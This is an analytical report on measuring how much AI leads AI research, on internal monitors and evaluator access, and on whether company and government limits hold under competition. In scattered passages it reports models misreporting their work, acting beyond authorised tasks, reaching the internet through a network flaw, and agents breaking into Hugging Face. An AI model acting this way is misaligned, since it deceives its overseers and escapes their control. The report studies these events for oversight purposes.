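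Counting the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI would measure the transfer of authority more directly, but somebody would have to define "major" and "mainly", and a board that approves a plan drafted by AI will probably report the decision as its own. Unsupervised spending is easier to define: it is the payments an AI agent makes without a person's approval. Banks could count these payments if agents had to identify themselves, but a company could lower its figure by having one employee approve a thousand purchases with a click. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it. Tax codes were hard to follow long before AI, so only an unusual rise in complexity would be informative.

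Economic statistics also arrive late. An expert quoted in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* points out that they describe the situation as it was some months ago, while much of the progress in AI is more recent. National figures would help in checking a trend over years but would be of little use as an early warning.

Boudreaux's warning signs apply to a single institution. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend in each than about its level. Time to decide is the easiest to collect, because office software already records it. Caseworkers went from almost twenty minutes a claim to under five when the drafts arrived, which could mean that the drafts were helpful or that nobody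 was reading the files. If overrides also fall while the system's scope widens, it becomes more likely that nobody is reading the files, and an auditor has reason to plant errors in some drafts to see whether caseworkers catch them.

A high figure for any of these measures may still be a good sign. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposals for overlooking this, since people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many are glad of the help. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations. Kulveit and colleagues list the problem among their open questions, along with where the tipping points lie. Proposed remedies include interviewing the people concerned and testing whether they can still predict what the system will do and get the particular result they had in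 mind. An artist who can produce the scene they pictured has gained power, while one who picks the best of twenty generated images is working more like a curator.

### What Anthropic publishes about its own research

AI companies have measured AI's role in their own research more closely than anyone has measured it in government or the wider economy. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a figure the public and governments could track, and the company plans to update it regularly.

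The figure depends on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it leads, and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic rated its work by examining internal records, including Slack messages. It found that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that no area was at AL5.

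Other figures from the same company give quite different impressions of the same year.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Research and development in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% | August 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude does with no person involved | None found | August 2026 |

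A tripwire at 50% would already have fired on two of these measures but not on the others, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of number. Even the share of code can be counted in several ways. *When AI builds itself* explains that Anthropic's leaders had put the share at 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. The 80% figure also misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude.

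All these shares can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. A reader of a post by Redwood Research objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes which work a company does. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude nobody would have made them. The fixes raised Claude's share of the work without taking any decision away from people.

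The volume of code is no better as a measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, gave one reason. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and every useful piece of code still needs as much of that work as before, then even instant coding could only double their useful output. On those assumptions, much of an eightfold rise must be code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

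Anthropic also publishes figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. A low block rate, like a low override rate, is ambiguous because it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. The company's three headline measurements cover automation, oversight and computing power. An outsider could not use any of them to judge how well the company could work if it had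 to switch Claude off.

### What outsiders want the companies to measure

In March 2026, before Anthropic published its index, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for AI companies. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, for example because AI agents leave detailed logs and people can monitor them continuously. But it can also widen the gap if agents produce more experiments than anyone can review, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

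Several of the metrics measure AI's influence more directly than its share of the work does. Companies could record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems hold, and how researchers divide their time. They could also re-examine old work to see how many errors got past review. Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough and that the metrics are most informative together. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers also find more defects in its output, that would be far more worrying than either change alone. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide any company that had gone much further than the others.

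By September, senior people inside the companies were asking for the same thing. The Greek news site Infocom reports on a paper whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity. The signatories want policymakers to examine how far AI research has become automated, because they fear that automation could compress years of progress into months. They also argue that as humans withdraw from the research, humans may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. One of their examples is from the summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion was so large that the independent investigators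 had to use AI to analyse it.

### A threshold that a company may already have crossed

Anthropic's safety policy includes a tripwire for automated research, an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Its first serious test left outsiders unsure where the company stood. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company was less confident of this than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, reports that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now score so high that the tests no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one.

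Anthropic then gave METR unusual access to its data and staff. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before anyone outside the company said so publicly. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the evidence that the company had crossed the threshold.

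The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. METR compared the present with the past, while the August report compared the present with the same company working without AI. Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI caused 60% of the increase. Without AI the rate would now be 1.4, so AI makes the research about 1.43 times as fast (2/1.4). A threshold of "twice as fast" would be met against the first baseline but far from met against the second, so whoever writes the threshold has to specify the baseline.

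Staff surveys don't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the survey used there gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its size, its framing and people's tendency to misjudge such things. Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret, because estimates differ on whether a fourfold gain is close to enough to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making staff about five times as fast would be enough.

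Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because the company being measured holds the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence but not the conclusions, and Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions about risk.

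A tripwire could build on this separation. The evaluator would see everything but publish only whether the company had crossed the threshold, and that finding would start the countdown to a decision without the company's agreement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by planning to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its own employees. Anthropic could still withdraw that access, however. A company with that power can usually prevent an unwelcome finding, so a law would have to guarantee the evaluators' access.

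### How much can change during the deliberation

Even a prompt and honest measurement may come too late if the deciding body is slow. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when there is little left to convert. The simplest such curve is the logistic, on which the odds (the share already converted divided by the share not yet converted) grow by the same factor in each period of equal length.

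Anthropic's figure rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The odds therefore went from 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, to 0.26/0.74, or 0.351, which is about 35 times as much. If a parliament started to deliberate in August and took as long as the rise had taken, six months, the odds would grow by the same factor again:

0.351 × 34.8 ≈ 12.2, and 12.2 / (1 + 12.2) ≈ 92%

Members who expected another 25-point rise would be preparing for a share of 51%, but they would be voting on an arrangement in which Claude led more than 90% of the research.

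This is an illustration, not a forecast, because infinitely many curves pass through two points and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the February figure was 0.5%, the share would reach 96%. If the curve levels off at half because some research will always need a person to lead it, the share would reach 49%. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude does not lead the company's research until mid-2027.

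Reading the same curve in reverse shows how early a tripwire must fire for the decision to take effect before the share passes 50%.

| Time from measurement to decision | Share at which the tripwire must fire |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 3% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% |

The time allowed for a decision has to include the time it takes to measure. Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September, when the true share on this curve would have been about 39%. If a legislature needs a year to act, the tripwire would have to fire when AI leads less than a thousandth of the work. Hardly anyone would take that alarm seriously, and they would often be right to dismiss it, because many technologies that reach a thousandth never get much further.

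Governments can shorten the deliberation by preparing for it, which is why the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the US government to work out its options before a threshold is crossed. A freeze is more dependable, because if the share isn't allowed to grow between the crossing and the vote, the length of the deliberation doesn't affect the outcome, although people lose the benefits in the meantime. MacAskill's proposed convention uses a one-month pause in the same way. A freeze is easy to enforce on a single agency, but freezing a single AI company gives its rivals an advantage.

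### Limits on capability

Another way to gain time is to measure what AI systems can do before anyone depends on them. IFP wants US government guidelines to include commitments under which reaching a certain capability triggers a safeguard or a decision about release. These capability limits could rise in steps over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity is one possible measure of capability.

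Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the N words that actually came the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words for each word. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

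This measure is a single number that a company can compute while a model is still in training, and it changes smoothly where scores on many tests jump or saturate. A limit based on it could force a decision before the model has any users who would suffer from a refusal.

But perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. This can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article.

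A company at the limit could game the measure by choosing test passages that its model finds hard. It could also respect the limit without cheating and put its effort into reinforcement learning, where gains in ability would not count, so the measure would no longer track what it was meant to track. Measures tend to lose their value in this way once something important depends on them. The benefits agency could likewise undermine its own measure by taking staff away from their ordinary work to train for drills.

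Limits based on computing power can go out of date in a similar way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods let a company build a leading model with fewer operations, a legislature that used only that threshold to identify the most capable systems would miss it.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but it could still be one of several measures. A limit could apply as soon as perplexity, performance on long tasks or the measured speed of research crossed a set threshold. Evading all three thresholds at once would be difficult, but using three would also cause more false alarms.

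However, no measure of capability can replace a measure of dependence. Reading a housing claim and checking the rent does not take superhuman ability, so the benefits agency could hand over 9,800 claims a day to a model that stays far below any such limit and still lose its caseworkers.

### Who sets the threshold, and who may move it

Any threshold will look arbitrary, as a speed limit does, because there is no special difference for the benefits agency between 5,001 claims and 4,999. A legislature can still defend its choice if it works backwards from something it wants to protect, as in the table of deliberation times, or from the number of claims that people must be able to decide in an emergency.

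IFP has proposed the most detailed scheme for thresholds on automated AI research, but it does not set the numbers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would develop them with companies and outside evaluators. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest automated research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. IFP does not think present conditions justify such a shift. It argues that concrete thresholds could help opposing sides agree, because they disagree largely about how far automation will go. For example, someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research tenfold loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

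The scheme has two gaps as a tripwire. First, crossing a threshold triggers "consideration", with no deadline or stated default, so a government could still be considering the matter when it was too late to act. Second, IFP opposes a legal duty to publish most of the figures on automation. It prefers that companies share them voluntarily and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. Companies could therefore stop publishing a figure as it approached the threshold.

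The companies' existing thresholds are looser still. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this by comparing early commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" to the first version of a product. Karnofsky accepts that they are vague and poorly justified, but argues that companies should release them anyway and improve them, because waiting for rigorous ones could take decades. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its commitments rather than complain that they lack rigour. The argument was reasonable for 2024, when the thresholds seemed distant. It is harder to apply to a threshold that a company may have crossed, because a revision at that point could improve the threshold or just let the company avoid it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a company whose model technically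 crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way will change the line or otherwise ignore it, and would rather see companies honour thresholds even then.

Thresholds need revision, as the saturated tests show, but it is dangerous to let the measured party revise one during or just before a crossing. A rule could let the agency or company propose a new threshold at any time, while leaving the decision to the body that set the old one. The change would apply only after that body had dealt with any crossing of the old threshold. If Anthropic's threshold proves too low, the company could argue for a higher one for its next models, but only after someone had publicly taken responsibility for letting the present ones continue.

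## What has happened to decision points when rivals were racing?

A distant limit is easy to keep, but keeping it gets much harder once a rival is about to overtake whoever stops. Since 2023, several AI companies, the US Defense Department and the EU have reached limits they had set for themselves while competitors were close. Embryo research and the 2020 vaccine race offer comparisons from outside AI. Understanding each case requires knowing what the rule required, who wanted to get past it, what happened, and which other explanations fit the outcome.

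### The model that OpenAI held back

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether the model stays within authorised tasks and reports truthfully on its own work. In September 2026 the company had commercial reasons to let a weak result pass. It had launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the next version, planned for October, was expected to be much better at working without human help.

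On 28 September OpenAI shelved that version. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

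OpenAI also stopped work twice that year because of incidents. In July the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training, Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet, and the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

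Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version and just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a standing rule that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

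A leading company thus gave up a planned release with a strong rival close behind. The sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and the decision was partly in the company's commercial interest, because businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Truthful reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new omissions may be milder, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI relaxed its standard.

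Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that a first round of temporary slowdowns had been a good first step. But he wanted pacing that others could predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two limits on its own work. It had decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced this. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

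The second limit is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the Amodei essay that announced both limits, recommended a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

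Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Even so, the training delay may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates a median delay of two to three days and thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic postponed only one training run, so most of the work that leads to better models continued. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly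 all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), used the same group's model to estimate a 37-day delay to a later milestone, superintelligence.

Each 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days because researchers carry on with the previous model. If a new model would make research 10% faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take 14/1.1, or about 12.7 days, with the new one, so researchers lose 1.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, they lose seven. The wait therefore sets research back least now, and much more in the situation for which Amodei wants it. Anthropic's acceptance of the wait today is weak evidence that the company would keep it then.

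No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out. The post adds that the delay does not apply to safety research, as Anthropic defines it, and that new Claude models went on sale ten days before the stock market debut. But the post also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. The share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. It remains possible, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested, that a pause in pretraining fell at a natural point in the company's cycle.

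Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although an index provider was adding the stock on the same day, which forces some funds to buy it. Amodei's account is that an earlier delay hurt more, because Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

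### What became of the promises to stop

Executives chose the timing and terms of these delays when they made them. Companies had earlier made a stricter commitment, to stop if measurements reached a set threshold. They changed those commitments as they got closer to the thresholds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied levels of capability to levels of protection. If the company's models outgrew its ability to protect them, it would pause training until its protections caught up. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model under the stricter third level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude some insider threats. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and provides for a delay mainly if the company both leads the race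 and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The company's other stated reasons were that the science of testing had turned out to be less clear-cut than it had hoped and that governments had not followed with rules for everyone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that by June the company was proposing a global mechanism and saying a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could show they had slowed.

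OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, followed a similar course. The first version, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical. At Critical, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

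In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and described stronger monitoring and security. Three months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both of which it had judged to be at that level, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Astra was also its first public model to meet the High threshold for AI that improves AI. These releases did not necessarily breach the policy, which required safeguards but not a permanent stop. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the models, also judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

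Not every revision can be blamed on competition, since early thresholds do need correcting. But the clause about rivals and Kaplan's argument are both explicitly about competition. In a July 2026 letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

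Newer promises have also met practical resistance. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them all the access this implies, because they also have trade secrets to protect. Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but his promise includes no threshold, and nobody outside the company can trigger it.

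### Autonomous weapons and a contract dispute

The US Defense Department requires senior officials to ratify certain autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The project may not proceed if these officials do nothing.

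Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The pressure has grown since 2022, as Russia and Ukraine fitted drones with more autonomy and the Pentagon planned its own swarms to deter China.

The review has survived more than a decade of this, but its effect is hard to judge. The department does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through it. A short list could mean that reviewers deterred bad projects, that designers kept within the exemptions, or that few such weapons were ready. Congress required regular reports on approvals in the defence policy act for 2025, which suggests that its members could not judge the review's effect either.

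A dispute in early 2026 tested a different kind of limit, one that a supplier had written into a contract. Anthropic provided Claude to the US defence department for classified work under an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In January the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such use permanently.

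Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. About an hour before it passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had used against firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. OpenAI says the agreement bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy, so it could widen what the contract allows by revising the policy. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

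Keeping its limit hurt Anthropic but did not ruin it, given that its share sale in November raised a record $81 billion. The limit was much less effective at restraining the department, because a rival was ready to supply what Anthropic would not. The two sides were arguing less about any particular weapon than about who should decide. Pentagon officials held that the decision belonged to the law and the armed forces and that no supplier should have a veto. That is a serious argument even for people who share Anthropic's doubts about the technology, since nobody elected the company. The dispute made the question public, but the law still leaves the decision largely to the department.

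### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 set rules on human oversight of AI for thousands of companies. Whoever builds a high-risk AI system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and switch it off. An organisation that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so the benefits agency would have these duties. The duties were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

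As the first date approached, companies and several governments asked for more time, and European politicians worried about falling behind the United States and China. The standards bodies had also not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and some member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. The delay also applies to the two-person check on biometric matches.

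By default, the duties would have started on time, so those who wanted a delay had to propose it publicly and win votes for it, which they did within a few months. Lawmakers explicitly chose to delay, and rejected a version in which the start would have depended on the Commission's own finding. Nobody can say how much of the delay was due to competition, because unfinished standards would have been a reason to wait even if Europe had no rivals.

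The postponement still affects delegation during the extra months. A private high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces an automated credit system in 2027 may therefore run it for years without the oversight features the original timetable would have required.

### Fourteen days in the laboratory

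The rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days shows that a long record of compliance can be misleading. An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee under Mary Warnock adopted it in 1984. At about 14 days the embryo forms the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, and can no longer split into twins. Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990. About a dozen countries did the same, and scientific guidelines extended it to many others.

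For about 25 years the rule stopped almost no one, because researchers could not keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and ended their experiments to stay within the limit. The rule was now preventing them from studying a stage at which many pregnancies fail. Laboratories elsewhere were growing monkey embryos for longer, so scientists could see what longer experiments on human embryos might teach them.

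In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond the 14-day limit from its list of prohibited research. Its new guidelines called for public discussion in each country and, where the public broadly supported longer experiments and the law allowed them, a special review of each project. British law did not change. In 2024 the country's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can do that.

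The timing fits the suspicion that people keep a limit only until it constrains them. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that nobody had reason to review the rule before longer experiments were possible. Either way, the decades before 2016 provide almost no evidence of how well the limit could withstand pressure. There is equally little evidence about a company's promise to stop at a capability that its models are years from reaching.

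The society could revise its guideline by itself, but British scientists had to persuade a legislature, and the statute outlasted the guideline. Researchers have found work that the statute does not cover. In 2023 several laboratories used stem cells to grow structures that resemble an embryo of about two weeks. Because these did not come from a fertilised egg, the law in Britain and many other countries did not count them as embryos.

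### A vaccine that had to wait

In the autumn of 2020, a limit held despite strong reasons to drop it. Companies and states were racing to produce the first Covid-19 vaccine, and Russia had already approved its own in August, before any large trial. More than 200,000 Americans had died, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ask for at least two months of safety data after the last dose, for half the participants in a trial, before it would authorise a vaccine for emergency use. No company could have met that condition by election day. White House officials held up the guidance for weeks. The FDA then published the standard in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and on 6 October the White House gave way, though Trump called the rule a political hit job.

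Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked. It applied for authorisation on 20 November, when it had the safety data, and the FDA granted it on 11 December after its advisers had met in public. The two-month rule therefore seems to have delayed the application by about eleven days. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, so even a short delay probably led to more deaths, although doses were scarce at first and took weeks to protect anyone.

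Several conditions helped the rule to survive. Selling a vaccine without authorisation was illegal, so silence from the FDA meant no sale. Every American competitor faced the same standard, so no company lost its place by meeting it. Nine of them had promised in September not to apply before a large trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. Patience was also in their interest, because many people would have refused a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. AI developers might lack that incentive, since customers often cannot see whether a developer took a shortcut. The vaccine rule also had to hold for only eleven days, which is much easier than holding for a year.

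### How far the cases support a pattern

| Limit | Who could lift it | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard for release | OpenAI | Stopped one model | Nearly two months without an update |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Anthropic | Set to run until January 2027 | At least six weeks on one training run |
| Company promises to stop at thresholds | The companies | Loosened | Possibly their position in the race |
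| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Defense Department | In force, with little published about results | Unknown |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Anthropic | Held, but OpenAI stepped in | A contract worth up to $200 million |
| EU duties on human oversight | EU lawmakers | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Compliance costs |
| 14-day guideline | A scientific society | Relaxed in 2021 | Knowledge of early development |
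| British 14-day law | Parliament | Outlasted the guideline | The same |
| Two months of vaccine safety data | FDA | Held | About eleven days, and probably lives |

These cases are only weak evidence that a limit holds when somebody outside the race controls it. The British statute and the vaccine rule were controlled from outside and held, while companies revised promises they controlled themselves. But EU lawmakers were also outside the race, and they moved their dates. Two of the three limits under outside control therefore held. If each had only a 50% chance of holding, there would still be a 50% chance that at least two of the three held.

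The table also includes only cases that became public. Companies announce delays that make them look good, and journalists look for broken promises. The public usually doesn't hear about it when a company quietly lowers an internal standard and its model then passes, or when engineers abandon a project early because they know it would fail a review. Nobody can count these missing cases, so the share of limits that held in this table can't be used to estimate how often limits hold in general.

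The AI companies also lost little from most of their delays. OpenAI kept selling its previous model, and Anthropic kept selling new ones while it postponed a training run. Both showed that they can stop for a few weeks when their leaders want to. It would be much harder for a company to stop because it crossed a threshold it had set years earlier, and to stay stopped while a rival overtook it. No AI company has yet done this publicly.

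## Under what conditions could these mechanisms survive competition?

A company that has stopped has a strong incentive to resume if a rival is overtaking it, and some researchers doubt that any limit on delegation can withstand that incentive for long. Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI's influence usually sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by evading them. A company might delegate to AI despite the spirit, or even the letter, of the law. Countries that kept such limits could also fall behind the rest, until the most powerful economies were those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps.

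### How competition selects for delegation

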